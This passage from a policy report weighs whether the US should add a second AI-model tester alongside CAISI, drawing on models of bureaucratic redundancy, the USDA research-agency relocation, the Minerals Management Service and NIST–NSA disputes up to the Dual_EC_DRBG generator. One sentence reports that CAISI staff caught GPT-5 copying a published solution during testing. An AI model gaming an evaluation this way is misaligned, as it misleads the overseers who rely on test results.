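Politics can also lead agencies to make the same errors. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015) uses the term "vertical structure" for the arrangements that connect a regulator to its political overseers. Two laboratories with different staff and methods are less independent than they look if one White House office can tell both to keep quiet.

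### The price in false alarms

Landau's argument concerns failures to catch an error. C. F. Larry Heimann, who studied NASA's decisions before and after the 1986 Challenger disaster, added a second kind of mistake. NASA can launch an unsafe shuttle, but it can also hold back a safe one. Heimann takes each office's error rates as given and models how the structure combines them. If any one office can stop a launch, fewer unsafe shuttles fly, but more safe ones stay on the ground. If every office must object before NASA stops a launch, the opposite happens.

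Applied to AI, the illustration needs one more number. Suppose that each tester also raises a false alarm on 10% of safe models.

| Arrangement | Dangerous models released | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One tester | 20% | 10% |
| Either of two can block, errors independent | 4% | 19% |
| Either of two can block, correlation 0.5 | 12% | 14.5% |
| Both must agree to block, errors independent | 36% | 1% |
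| Both must agree to block, correlation 0.5 | 28% | 5.5% |

Adding a second tester makes the public less safe if both testers must agree before the government blocks a release. If either can block a release, two independent testers will stop nearly one in five safe models.

Whether that trade is worth making depends on how many models are dangerous. If 5 in every 100 are, adding an independent tester with the power to block would, on average, prevent 0.8 dangerous releases and wrongly block about 8.6 more safe models for every 100 models tested. The trade makes sense only if one dangerous release is worse than about 11 needless blocks, even before counting the second tester's pay. If only 1 model in 100 were dangerous, the figure would be about 56. Correlated errors halve both the dangers caught and the false alarms added, so these ratios don't change, but the salaries stay the same.

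A government can avoid some of this trade-off by treating an alarm as a reason to look again. Two independent testers with these error rates would disagree on 32% of dangerous models and 18% of safe ones, and officials could spend more time on those models. Landau's point was that a lone tester gives officials no such disagreements to act on. The second look can be simple. CAISI staff read the transcripts and caught GPT-5 copying a published solution. But a closer look takes time, and a 30-day window may be too short.

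### When agencies rely on each other

Unlike an aircraft part, an agency might put in less effort because it has a backup. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, built a mathematical model around this difference. In the model, a political superior decides how many agencies should handle a task. The agencies have their own policy goals, which may be opposed to the superior's, and they choose their policies or how much effort to make.

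Ting found that adding agencies can help the superior when none of them shares the superior's goals. It helps less when even one agency has similar goals, because that agency would do roughly what the superior wants anyway. Several agencies can also do worse than one, because each may do too little in the hope that the others will do the work, a problem economists call free riding.

It doesn't take much slacking to cancel the benefit of a second tester. Suppose each of the invented testers, knowing that the other will also check the model, becomes careless and misses 45% of dangers instead of 20%. Even if their errors are independent, the pair now misses about 20%, as many as one careful tester would miss alone, though the government is paying for two.

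Ting also found that a superior who can take a task away from one agency may not need a second. CAISI already faces that threat, since no statute protects its role. But in Ting's model, an arrangement succeeds when the superior gets what they want. A rival agency or the threat of losing the task may therefore produce accurate findings or reassuring ones, depending on which the president wants. Freeman and Rossi note that overlap can give a president two chances to get a policy through, because a second agency may agree to what the first resists.

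Foarta (2022), in *How Organizational Capacity Can Improve Electoral Accountability*, models several agencies of different ability carrying out the same policy, and finds that this overlap can help voters hold politicians to account. But her model concerns elections, and voters have little to judge when tests are classified.

Companies can exploit overlap too. Freeman and Rossi cite accounts of the 2008 financial crisis in which banks appealed to friendly regulators for help against stricter ones. An AI developer with two testers could give the more lenient one better access. But having two testers could also hurt the developer. *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that overlapping agencies raised contractors' compliance costs in Chinese public-private partnerships. Chinese infrastructure contracts are very different from AI testing,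 but duplicate forms and meetings would probably raise AI developers' costs too.

### Four tools for sharing a job

Freeman and Rossi doubt that merging the agencies, the obvious remedy, usually works. Congress seldom agrees to a merger, and the agencies' quarrel can continue inside the merged agency. Biber (2012), in a reply to their article, says the choice between lumping decisions together and splitting them up will always exist. Freeman and Rossi concentrate on four ways for separate agencies to work together.

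**Consultation.** One agency decides, but it hears from another first. The duty can be weak or strong:

- A law may merely allow an agency to consult, which it could usually do anyway.
- It may require consultation and leave the agency free to ignore the advice. NIST's role in designing the classified benchmark looks like this.
- It may require a public answer. When the EPA writes pesticide rules, it must publish comments that the agriculture and health departments send within 30 days, together with its reply.
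- It may make the advice the default. The federal energy regulator must follow other agencies' recommendations on hydropower licences unless it publishes findings that they conflict with the law.
- It may require the other agency's consent, which amounts to a veto.

Freeman and Rossi think consultation is most useful for opening up an agency with a closed culture, but it has to come early. Before the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the agency approving offshore drilling had apparently made up its mind by the time government ocean scientists raised their concerns. Consultation may also have come too late in the Fable 5 episode, since CAISI's director reportedly joined the talks only after Commerce had sent its order.

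**Interagency agreements** are memoranda that set out which agency does what. Agencies can write them quickly and change them easily, but courts generally won't enforce them, and an unhappy agency can stop one from working by not cooperating. In food safety, a newspaper report that Freeman and Rossi quote counted more than 15 agencies and 71 agreements, yet in 2008 Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) still found coordination ineffective.

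Permits for power lines on federal land offer a better comparison, because the same problem produced two agreements. In 2005 Congress told the Energy Department to coordinate the permits. Nine agencies signed an agreement the next year with that department in the lead, but little changed, and applicants still had to go from one agency to the next. A new agreement in 2009, which the White House helped negotiate, set deadlines and created a single shared record. It also moved the lead to the departments that managed the land or, for other projects, to the main energy regulator.

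The 2009 agreement changed several things at once, and Freeman and Rossi's evidence is mainly the agreement's terms rather than a measured fall in waiting times. It therefore doesn't show that the lead should go to whoever controls what everyone needs, which for AI testing might mean whoever has access to the models.

In joint rulemaking, two agencies write one regulation together. In 2009 American car makers faced fuel-economy rules from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), planned greenhouse-gas rules from the EPA and separate standards from California. At President Obama's urging, the two federal agencies formed joint technical teams, which often met daily. NHTSA used EPA research to improve its computer model, though each agency kept its own model. NHTSA could let companies pay fines instead of complying and the EPA could not, but the agencies settled this difference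 too. The major car makers promised not to challenge the joint regulation in court.

The GAO's favourable review is the best evidence that Freeman and Rossi offer for close cooperation. But the circumstances made cooperation easier, since the industry wanted one national standard, the president wanted a deal, and both agencies stood to gain. Joint rules made up only 3.9% of federal rules in 2010. Freeman was also not a detached observer, because she had worked in the Obama White House on several of the initiatives that the article describes.

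The car regulators adopted common inputs to reduce the differences between their results, which is sensible when companies need to know what standard to meet. AI testers should be careful about copying them, because two testers who used common inputs might also remove the differences that reveal a mistake. Camacho and Glicksman (2019), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, warn against confusing overlap with coordination. Agencies overlap when they do the same job and coordinate when they work together, and they can do either without the other.

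**Presidential coordination.** A president can set deadlines, put a White House office in charge or have officials circulate drafts between agencies. Freeman and Rossi think this is most necessary when agencies are in serious conflict, because agreements and joint rules depend on some willingness to cooperate. Without that willingness, someone needs the power to settle the dispute. After the financial crisis, Congress created a council of financial regulators and gave it the role of settling disputes between its members.

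More recent work offers weaker support for coordination from above. Kim (2025), in *The Role of Information and Inequality on Political Institutions*, models agencies with limited attention and finds that they coordinate best when they want similar policies, but that the president's ability to invest in coordination weakens their incentives to coordinate. Shah (2019), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, argues that writing a duty to coordinate into law can make it unclear who in the executive branch answers for a decision. In AI policy, the vague wording of the June order had the same effect, even without a statute.

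### When a second tester is worth its cost

For rivalry to help, the two testers must be able to make different mistakes. CAISI and the NSA are a promising pair because the NSA can use classified knowledge of real attacks, while CAISI can publish its methods and let outsiders find the errors. The advantage shrinks if both agencies see only what the developer chooses to show them, or if one official can suppress both reports.

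Each tester should also record its finding before it sees the other's. This makes free riding easier to spot, because a careless tester builds up a record of missed dangers under its own name. Afterwards the two should compare everything, including the transcripts.

A named official should be responsible for resolving disagreements between testers. That official should be able to order more tests and should have to answer both reports in writing, as the EPA does with pesticide rules. If secrecy prevents publication, the answer could go to the congressional intelligence committees. Giving each tester an automatic veto makes sense only for dangers so severe that stopping one would justify a dozen or more needless delays.

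The burden on the developer matters too, particularly while testing is voluntary and a company can withdraw. Doran (2011), in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy*, favours encouraging overlap in the design of government programmes and discouraging it in their implementation. For AI models, that could mean two agencies writing separate tests and one team running them on shared computers, so that the company deals with one set of engineers. A fault in the shared equipment could spoil both agencies' results, though, so the second agency should sometimes repeat a test itself.

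Finally, a second tester is worth funding only if the money would not do more good at the first. In the illustration, adding a second tester with partly correlated errors cuts the share of missed dangers from 20% to 12%. If the same budget could cut the first tester's miss rate to 12%, the public would get equal protection without the extra false alarms. CAISI is so thinly staffed that this alternative deserves serious consideration. A new laboratory would probably also recruit some of CAISI's staff, which could weaken its testing, and every figure in the table depends on the first tester staying as good as it was.

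## How do agencies lose expertise?

Expertise dilution is the loss of usable skill when experts leave, when managers scatter them or load them with other work, or when decision-makers stop listening to them. For example, if a new laboratory recruits CAISI's testers, some of their skill can be lost in the move between offices. Dilution is easy to overlook because an office can keep its name and even its headcount while it happens.

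### Why officials become experts

Much of what officials learn is worth little to another employer. *Policy Influence, Agency-Specific Expertise, and Exit* (Bertelli and Lewis, 2013) gives the example of knowing how to use an agency's antiquated database, which earns nobody a higher salary elsewhere. Senior officials can often earn more outside government, so it isn't obvious why they would spend years learning such things.

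*Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) models that choice mathematically, with a legislature and an official over two periods. Officials are either "zealots", who care about what policy achieves, or "slackers", who care only about their pay. In the first period, the official decides whether to make the effort to become an expert. An expert can foresee how a policy will turn out, while others have to guess. The legislature decides how much discretion to give the official, meaning how far the official may move policy from what the legislature would have chosen. In the second period, the official can take a better-paid job outside government or try to stay, which succeeds with probability p.

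Slackers never learn, because expertise brings them no extra pay, and they always leave. A zealot who plans to stay learns only if

gain now + p × (gain later − pay given up) > cost of learning

The "gain now" is what expertise lets the zealot achieve in the first period. The "gain later" is how much more the zealot would like the resulting policy if they stayed on, with an expert's wider discretion, than if a replacement took over.

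Officials need both job security and influence to have enough reason to learn, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose learning costs 10, the gain now is 6, the gain later is 9 and the pay given up is 3. With a fully secure job (p = 1), the left side is 12 and the zealot learns. If the chance of keeping the job falls to one half, the left side falls to 9 and the zealot doesn't learn. The left side also falls to 9 if the job stays secure but the zealot loses influence, which cuts the later gain from 9 to 6.

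Schedule F, a plan to let the government dismiss many mid- and high-level career officials at will, would lower p. Its supporters hope it would make the civil service more responsive and effective. The Democracy Reform Primer Series' *Implementing Schedule F* cites research linking merit-based systems to better performance and less corruption.

In Gailmard and Patty's model, the only officials who become experts have policy views of their own, and they use their discretion partly to pursue those views. This is a problem for anyone who wants neutral experts. A government that drove out every tester with opinions about AI might be left with testers who had never made the effort to learn much about it.

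The model fits AI testers imperfectly, though. It assumes that some of an official's skill loses its value outside government, and that learning doesn't raise outside pay so much that slackers learn too. AI companies want people who can find weaknesses in AI systems, so someone indifferent to policy might well train in a government laboratory and then leave. The greater danger with testers is probably losing them after they have learned the work.

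Politics can also push experts out. *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government* (Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2016) found that senior career executives leave in greater numbers than average when a president with different policies takes over, though not "in droves", according to Federal News Network. The number of departures doesn't show why they leave. Lewis and Limbocker note that presidents may target particular people, or that officials may expect a conflict and leave before the new president arrives.

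### What happened when two research agencies moved

In June 2019 the Agriculture Department announced it would move most posts in two research agencies from Washington to the Kansas City region. One, the Economic Research Service (ERS), employs mostly economists, who study subjects such as food safety and farm trade. The other, the National Institute of Food and Agriculture (NIFA), awards research grants. Staff had about four months to decide whether to go.

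More than half left instead, according to *Agency Relocations* (2022), an analysis of personnel records and output by GAO, Congress's auditor. The table shows permanent full-time staff on September 30, the last day of each fiscal year. The move took effect on that day in 2019.

| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERS, all staff | 273 | 210 | 193 | 246 |
| ERS, more than two years' service | 229 | 177 | 88 | 83 |
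| NIFA, all staff | 288 | 197 | 183 | 246 |
| NIFA, more than two years' service | 236 | 165 | 56 | 51 |

By 2021 ERS had 168 economists, three more than before the move, but the number of experienced people had fallen by almost two thirds and was still declining as the total rose. An official who looked only at the total would have wrongly concluded that the agency had recovered.

The agencies' output recovered faster than their experience. ERS published fewer research reports and journal articles in fiscal years 2019 and 2020, but the number of reports returned to about its previous level in 2021. NIFA's median time to process and fund a competitive grant rose from 205 days to 235, then fell below its level in any of the previous five years. The worst delay was in work that only a handful of people had known how to do. NIFA lost seven of its eight budget staff, and by March 31, 2020, it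 had made no payments on that year's 454 capacity grants, which support research at state universities and similar bodies. By the same date a year earlier, it had begun paying 99% of that year's capacity grants.

Most of the measurable damage from the move lasted about two years. GAO had no comparison group, so it is hard to separate the move's effects from those of the pandemic, which arrived six months later and disrupted work but also made it easier to recruit people who wanted to work from home. Counting reports, however, can't show whether a newcomer's report is as good as a veteran's. One NIFA employee told the public radio station WFDD that they had gone from two or three programmes to as many as seven and were two years behind. Two years is a long time in AI testing, where a benchmark can stop being useful within months.

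Department staff warned in internal briefings that staff losses at ERS would probably be between 65% and 75%, yet the department's savings estimate assumed that nobody would leave. In an earlier report, GAO concluded that because of such weaknesses, the department's leaders may not have made the best choice for their own stated aims, which included attracting and keeping highly qualified staff.

In 2025 USDA planned a much broader relocation. Federal News Network's *USDA expects fewer employees will refuse relocation as laid-off feds struggle to find jobs* (2025) attributes the expected drop in refusals to the weak job market. A bad job market keeps employees at an agency by reducing the pay they could earn elsewhere. Frontier AI testers can probably find other work, so a government relocating them shouldn't count on this effect.

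### A unit of thirty people

Simple arithmetic shows how slowly a small unit recovers if it keeps hiring at its usual pace:

next year's staff = (1 − a) × staff + hires

Here a is the share of staff who leave in a normal year. Suppose a unit of 30 people, about CAISI's size, normally loses 15% of its staff a year and hires 4.5 people a year on average, so it stays at 30. If 12 people then leave because of a move, 18 remain. A year later the unit has 0.85 × 18 + 4.5 = 19.8 people, and over the next three years it grows to 21.3, 22.6 and 23.7. Over the four years, it loses roughly 38 person-years of work.

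To get back to 30 people within a year, the hypothetical unit would have to hire about 15, more than three times its usual number. The Agriculture agencies similarly increased their hiring, with ERS going from nine hires in fiscal year 2018 to 71 in fiscal year 2020. That is why their headcounts recovered faster than the hypothetical unit's and why most of their staff were new.

The formula counts all staff equally, regardless of seniority. Losing the 12 people who designed the tests does more harm than losing 12 recent graduates, and the people with the best outside offers may well leave first. The formula also assumes that hiring stays constant. ERS and NIFA officials told GAO that they had too few managers left to help make hiring decisions, which slowed the hiring of replacements.

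Finally, the formula assumes that the people who remain keep leaving at the old rate. If the extra work raises annual losses to 25%, the unit loses 4.5 of its 18 people each year and hires 4.5, so it stays at 18.

### Experts who no longer work together

Experts can stay in government and still lose much of their usefulness if they are scattered among people who do other work. Before 1982 the US Geological Survey, a scientific agency, collected royalties on oil and gas from federal and Native American land through 11 regional offices. Carrigan (2012) recounts in *Structured to Fail?* how a federal commission blamed the survey for losing several hundred million dollars a year. Some oil companies were taking oil from the field without reporting it. The commission thought the job needed financial managers and a central accounting system, which an agency of scientists had never managed to provide.

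Splitting up a team of AI testers could do similar harm. A team of 30 has 435 pairs of colleagues who could check each other's work, while three teams of ten in separate agencies have 135 in total. Separate teams can catch one another's mistakes, but only if each is big enough to run a whole test and understand the result.

### When the countable job wins

A well-staffed team can also neglect the work it was hired for because its managers reward something else. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models this problem with a worker who divides effort between several tasks and an employer who can't observe that effort directly, so pays according to measured results.

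Holmstrom and Milgrom explain as follows why employers sometimes pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output. Suppose a worker has two tasks and earns base pay plus a bonus for results on each. Effort on one task makes effort on the other more tiring, so the worker compares what an extra hour on each would earn. If the employer can measure only the first task, the second earns no bonus, and raising the bonus on the first draws hours away from the second. The employer may do better to offer no bonus and rely on the effort people will make for a flat wage.

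Bonuses matter less in the civil service, but promotions and budgets can have the same effect. If managers count completed evaluations, they will get more of them, but the hours testers spend reading transcripts for signs of cheating would add nothing to the count. In a related case, ERS kept up its legally required outlook reports during the move while its other research output fell.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer who puts easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another can reward the first strongly without drawing effort away from the second. That would be a reason not to ask the same people to test AI models and to help companies sell them.

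Carrigan tested whether mixed purposes hurt real agencies. Under President George W. Bush, the White House budget office scored federal programmes on whether they met their goals, and Carrigan averaged these scores for each of 144 agencies. The 38 that combined regulation with other work scored 47.9 out of 100, compared with 56.9 for the rest. If the two groups were alike, a gap that large would appear less than 2% of the time. The gap stayed at about nine points after he controlled for agencies' budgets and political leanings. A Cato Institute review of his later book gives a larger gap, 32%, between mixed agencies and those that only regulate, but few agencies only regulate.

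The scores are open to doubt because agencies with a conservative reputation did better under a conservative president. The difference in reputation between the Labor and Interior departments accounted for about 11 points, more than the drop in score for agencies with mixed purposes. Still, that drop remained after adjusting for reputation, and combining other kinds of work mostly did no clear harm.

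### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) is the usual example of an agency ruined by conflicting purposes. The Interior Department created it in 1982 to take over royalty collection from the Geological Survey, and soon also put it in charge of leasing offshore tracts to oil companies and regulating their drilling. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped. A month later Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would divide the agency's "three distinct and conflicting missions" among three bodies.

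Carrigan doubts that tax collection corrupted safety regulation, and his evidence on that point is good. The revenue and safety staff worked far apart. In 2008, 56% of the agency's accounting and budget staff were in Colorado and only 0.4% were in Louisiana, where 69% of its engineers and investigators worked. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) reports his observation that the notorious gifts and sexual relationships with oil company staff mostly involved the revenue side. When companies corrected their production figures, the offshore staff didn't even pass the corrections to the people checking royalties.

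Outside pressure looks more important. From 1986 to 2009, GAO wrote 34 reports mainly about royalties and seven mainly about offshore operations. In years when a House oversight committee called MMS in to discuss revenue problems, the revenue group's budget grew about $9 million a year more than the offshore group's. In other years the difference was not significant. Between 1983 and 1997, the revenue staff grew from 466 to 691, while the offshore staff shrank from almost 1,100 to 853 and funding for the regulatory programme fell by 24%.

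Congress can measure missing royalties in dollars, but it can't count the accidents that inspectors prevent. So Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem may have arisen after all, with Congress shifting its attention to the measurable task.

Carrigan's case is weaker on leasing, because the people who arranged the drilling worked closely with the people who regulated it. He puts more weight there on political pressure from Congress, presidents and the public, who wanted more oil. He may be right, but an agency with no role in leasing might have found that pressure easier to resist.

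In the 2017 book-length version of *Structured to Fail?*, Carrigan argues that separating two groups makes each group's goal clearer but stops them from helping each other, so that "correcting one problem introduces another." An agency with conflicting goals can therefore do better than two separate agencies if the tasks depend on each other. Testing AI models and writing standards for those tests are interdependent in this way, but it is harder to see how having to promote American AI abroad would make an agency better at testing models.

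### Experts whom nobody hears

More expertise would have done MMS little good, because the agency wasn't using what it had. The Denver Post's *Tracking down Minerals Management Service's dysfunctional history of drilling oversight* (2010) reported that the agency had suppressed its own scientists' warnings about the effects of Arctic drilling on wildlife. Six years before the Deepwater Horizon spill, a consultant also reported that the device meant to stop blowouts might not work in deep water, and the agency required no changes.

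Ignoring experts also reduces the supply of them. In Gailmard and Patty's model, influence over policy is the reward for learning, so an official who expects to have none stops learning even if the job is safe. Consistent with this, Bertelli and Lewis found in survey data that federal executives were more likely to intend to leave when their agency's senior executives had little influence over policy. Executives with agency-specific skills were less likely to want to leave, and those with good outside options were generally more likely to. AI testers probably have few agency-specific skills and good outside options, which would make them harder to keep.

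Mark Richardson also surveyed federal executives for *Politicization and Expertise*. Those whose policy views differed from their political bosses' were more likely to think their agency had become politicised. Executives who thought so were more likely to leave and did less to build their knowledge of policy. *Career Civil Servants' Socially Embedded Responses to Democratic Backsliding* combined a survey, interviews and a focus group in Israel during the government's attempt to curb the Supreme Court. Officials who saw the plan as a threat to democracy expected to lose influence. They were more inclined to quit, and those who stayed were less likely to speak up or work hard.

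These studies can't fully separate politicisation from disagreement, since someone who dislikes the new leaders may both perceive politicisation and want to leave. But they suggest staffing figures can miss part of the loss of expertise. If the White House did tell CAISI to stay out of interagency meetings, as CNN's sources said, some of its testers may have stopped learning how to advise officials long before they resigned.

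### When a move builds expertise

Moving experts can also increase the number a government has. In Gailmard and Patty's model, a higher government wage makes an expert more likely to stay, and wider discretion makes learning worthwhile. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) find that well-designed pay and promotion rules can encourage motivated officials to gain expertise and stay, even when politicians can't promise not to interfere. The right rules depend on whether the private sector values the same skills, so a pay scale that works for farm economists may not work for AI testers. More computing power could help too, by letting testers run experiments they couldn't run in their old office.

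The royalty collectors who left the Geological Survey in 1982 are a mixed example. At MMS they had their own office near Denver, which hired people with accounting and audit experience. Its staff grew by almost half over the next 15 years, but the office was slower to become competent. It received a request to review 11 accounts belonging to Native American landowners, and 17 months later it had finished three. It admitted to Congress that it had lost the request for almost a year.

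Suppose the invented unit of 30 again loses 12 people in the move, but higher pay and more influence cut annual departures to 10% of staff and raise hiring to six people a year. The unit then grows from 18 people to 22.2, 26.0, 29.4 and 32.4 over the next four years, and continues to grow towards 60. It still spends more than three years below its original size, and the gains depend on the new employer keeping its promises about pay and influence.

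How many employees leave at the start depends partly on the terms of the move, which is a reason to ask employees about the terms first. A manager could ask everyone in a unit of 30 within a week. Agriculture Department leaders told managers not to collect employees' views on the relocation. Union officials said that some employees would have stayed on if the department had chosen a city closer to Washington, such as Raleigh.

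## What did the NIST and NSA dispute over computer security show?

NIST first competed with the NSA in the 1980s over who should set the rules for protecting the government's unclassified computers. Congress gave the job to NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, which had 17 people working on it. This episode is the closest precedent for a small civilian office like CAISI sharing a field with an intelligence agency, and it produced one clear success and one bad failure.

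### The 1984 directive

The NSA had traditionally protected classified systems, while the bureau wrote standards for ordinary government computers. In September 1984 President Reagan changed this division with National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), the *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984). The directive also covered systems holding "sensitive, but unclassified" information whose loss could harm national security. It made the NSA's director the national manager for computer security, with authority to review and approve all standards. The bureau could still issue standards, but only with the approval of a steering group made up mostly of cabinet members.

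The NSA had sought this role. Clinton Brooks, an assistant to its director, wrote in an internal memo that the agency had "engineered" the directive, according to *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a web page by EPIC, the privacy group that obtained the memo.

The directive did address a real problem. GAO surveyed 25 computer systems in civilian agencies and found minimum safeguards on only five. GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) called the directive a positive step.

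Opposition grew in October 1986, when National Security Adviser John Poindexter defined "sensitive" to include economic, financial, industrial and agricultural information. *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), a House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology report on the bill that became law, records objections from database companies, engineers and civil-liberties lawyers. Raymond Kammer, the bureau's deputy director, testified that the definition covered any data anyone would spend money on. Poindexter's successor withdrew the definition in March 1987.

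### What Congress gave NIST

The *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1988) made the bureau responsible for standards protecting sensitive information in federal computers, except classified and certain military systems. The bureau had to draw on the NSA's guidelines only as far as it judged them suitable. The commerce secretary could make the standards binding. Only the president could overrule them, and could not delegate that power. When overruling a standard, the president had to notify two congressional committees and publish the decision.

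On paper this was a strong position: NIST decided, the NSA advised, and anyone who overruled NIST had to do it in public.

The NSA's director, William Odom, objected that the bill would create a programme duplicating the NSA's. Kammer thought the two agencies would complement each other, but acknowledged that the NSA had technical skills that the bureau lacked and was unlikely to acquire. In *The Computer Security Act of 1987*, GAO's Socolar (1987) supported civilian control and warned that the bureau's capability would have to grow significantly. According to the CIA's *Update on Computer Security Legislation*, the NSA's strategy was to delay the bill in the hope that Congress would run out of time.

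The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the new duties would cost the bureau $4 million to $5 million a year. The table shows what the bureau received, using figures from *Information Security and Privacy in Network Environments*, a 1994 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

| Fiscal year | Appropriation for computer security | Money from other agencies | Full-time staff |
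|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $1.0 million | $0.7 million | 17 |
| 1989 | $2.7 million | $0.8 million | 33 |
| 1991 | $3.3 million | $1.6 million | 37 |
| 1993 | $3.9 million | $2.1 million | 35 |
| 1995 (estimate) | $4.5 million | $2.0 million | 38 |

Seven years after the act, the programme's annual appropriation had grown by only $3.5 million, before adjusting for inflation. Much of the rest of its money came from other agencies, mainly the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The civilian programme therefore relied partly on funding from the department it was meant to counterbalance.

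The NSA's budget and headcount were secret, but outside estimates put its staff in the tens of thousands. Most of them worked on intercepting foreign communications, so the NSA's lead over NIST in people who could write a security standard was smaller than the difference in total staff, though still enormous.

### The memorandum of 1989

In March 1989 the directors of the two agencies signed a memorandum on carrying out the act. It created a working group, with three members from each agency, to review techniques for protecting sensitive information before NIST disclosed them. If the agencies could not settle a disagreement within 60 days, either could take it to the secretaries of commerce and defence, or to the president through the National Security Council. NIST could not act on the matter in the meantime.

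Neither agency had a majority in the group, but an unresolved objection from the NSA was enough to stop the work.

Two months later, Socolar (1989) of the GAO told Congress in *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum* that NIST appeared to have given the NSA more than the advisory role in the act. The act let the president veto a standard publicly after Commerce had issued it, but the memorandum allowed issues to go to the president privately before then. NIST replied that the procedure covered only proposed research projects, but Socolar pointed out that the NSA could still cause long delays to work NIST thought worthwhile. The memorandum also committed NIST to accepting the NSA's security ratings of certain computer systems without further evaluation.

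The NSA had a serious argument for early review. Brooks told OTA that if the agency waited for NIST to propose a standard, the technique would already be public. An encryption method that hinders American eavesdropping can't be made secret again once foreign governments have read it.

Officials at both agencies also told OTA that no president had ever used the act's veto, which they took as a sign of good cooperation. This is weak evidence, because a president would have no reason to veto a standard that the NSA had already privately stopped or changed.

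The history of the digital signature standard suggests that the NSA influenced NIST's standards. A digital signature lets a recipient check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. NIST's members of a joint working group with the NSA initially preferred RSA, a method that could both sign and encrypt messages. GAO found from NIST memoranda that the agencies dropped that plan in favour of a technique, developed with NSA funding, that could only sign. RSA's patent also gave NIST a reason to avoid it, and the NSA said that the released papers did not show every level of discussion. But NIST had already abandoned, at the NSA's request, an earlier search for a public-key standard that began in 1982.

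The agencies proposed the new method in 1991. They doubled the maximum size of one of its key numbers, from 512 to 1,024 bits, after outsiders criticised the method as too weak. NIST issued the standard in 1994, twelve years after it had first asked for proposals.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but leave the police a way to listen. Each chip had a key split into two parts. Two government offices, one of them at NIST, would each hold a part and release it when investigators had legal authority for a wiretap.

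The NSA designed the chip's cipher and kept it secret. Manufacturers could put it only in tamper-resistant hardware, and customers had to take the government's word that it was secure. NIST published the standard, but Whitfield Diffie, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, told Congress that it seemed to be "under the effective control" of a Defense Department agency.

Kammer (1994), by then deputy director of NIST, reminded Congress that the Computer Security Act made NIST responsible for protecting unclassified systems. He argued that using the NSA's designs made sense because people considered its cryptographic abilities the best in the world. But NIST had also taken on a job that had little to do with judging ciphers. It estimated that running the two offices holding the keys would cost $16 million a year, more than three times its entire appropriation for computer security.

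In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way to defeat the scheme. Each call carried a data field that investigators needed to recover the call's key. Only a 16-bit checksum protected the field, so a user could generate forgeries until one passed, after about 65,000 attempts on average. The user could then make an encrypted call that investigators could not unlock. OTA noted that a more open inspection beforehand would have let officials deal with such problems before newspapers reported them.

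The NSA's cipher held up better than the system built around it, which hardly anyone outside government wanted to buy. The agency declassified the cipher in 1998, and academics soon found an attack on 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling, but not on the full version.

The NSA also had influence beyond the standards because it carried out the technical reviews that decided which encryption products American companies could export. The administration promised easier exports for products that gave the government access, while the NSA's director denied using export controls to force companies to adopt them. Whatever the intention, a company choosing an encryption method had to consider the NSA's view even where NIST had the legal authority over standards.

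### AES and the open competition

By the mid-1990s the government also needed to replace the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM had designed in the 1970s and banks used widely. According to a declassified NSA history by Thomas Johnson, the agency helped IBM strengthen DES against every attack except trying all the possible keys. But it also tried to get the key cut from 64 bits to 48, which would have made trying them all much easier. The NSA and IBM compromised on 56 bits.

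In 1997 NIST opened a public competition for the replacement, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). It accepted 15 designs from teams around the world and published them all. Entrants had good reason to look for weaknesses in their rivals' designs, and cryptographers found a successful attack on one entry, Magenta, at the conference where its designers presented it. NIST narrowed the field to five and asked for more analysis. In October 2000 it chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and issued the standard the next year.

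Here too the NSA contributed, estimating how the finalists would perform in hardware and judging all five secure enough for unclassified government data. But NIST ran the competition and published its reasons, and other cryptographers could check the NSA's advice against their own findings. In 2003 the government also approved AES for classified information, up to top secret with the longer keys.

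Seven NIST employees signed the final report on the choice. NIST's staff needed enough skill to run a fair contest and understand the results, but they did not have to match the NSA's expertise, because researchers elsewhere did much of the work of attacking the entries.

This method would be harder to use for AI. The competition took almost four years to choose a winner, while some AI tests stop being useful within months. Publishing a good cipher does not weaken it, since its security depends on the key, but publishing a test's questions can ruin the test if developers train a model on them. CAISI could let outsiders attack its methods or its old tests, but not everything it uses.

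### How Dual_EC_DRBG could be predictable

Encryption software makes its keys from random numbers. An eavesdropper who can predict those numbers can work out the keys, however strong the cipher. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four approved random-number generators. The NSA had designed one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG.

That generator relies on two public constants, P and Q, which are points on a mathematical curve. A computer can easily multiply such a point by a whole number. At the sizes used here, nobody knew a practical way to work backwards from the answer to the number. The generator keeps a secret number, s, and uses it twice:

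output = s × Q

next secret = s × P

An eavesdropper who sees the output can't recover s. But suppose the person who chose the constants knows a number d for which P = d × Q. That person can multiply the output by d:

d × output = d × s × Q = s × P = next secret

An example with ordinary numbers shows why this works, though such numbers are far too easy to divide to be secure. If Q is 5 and d is 7, then P is 5 × 7 = 35. With a secret of 4, the output is 4 × 5 = 20 and the next secret is 4 × 35 = 140. Someone who knows d can multiply the output by 7 to get the same 140, and then predict everything the generator produces until it takes in fresh randomness.

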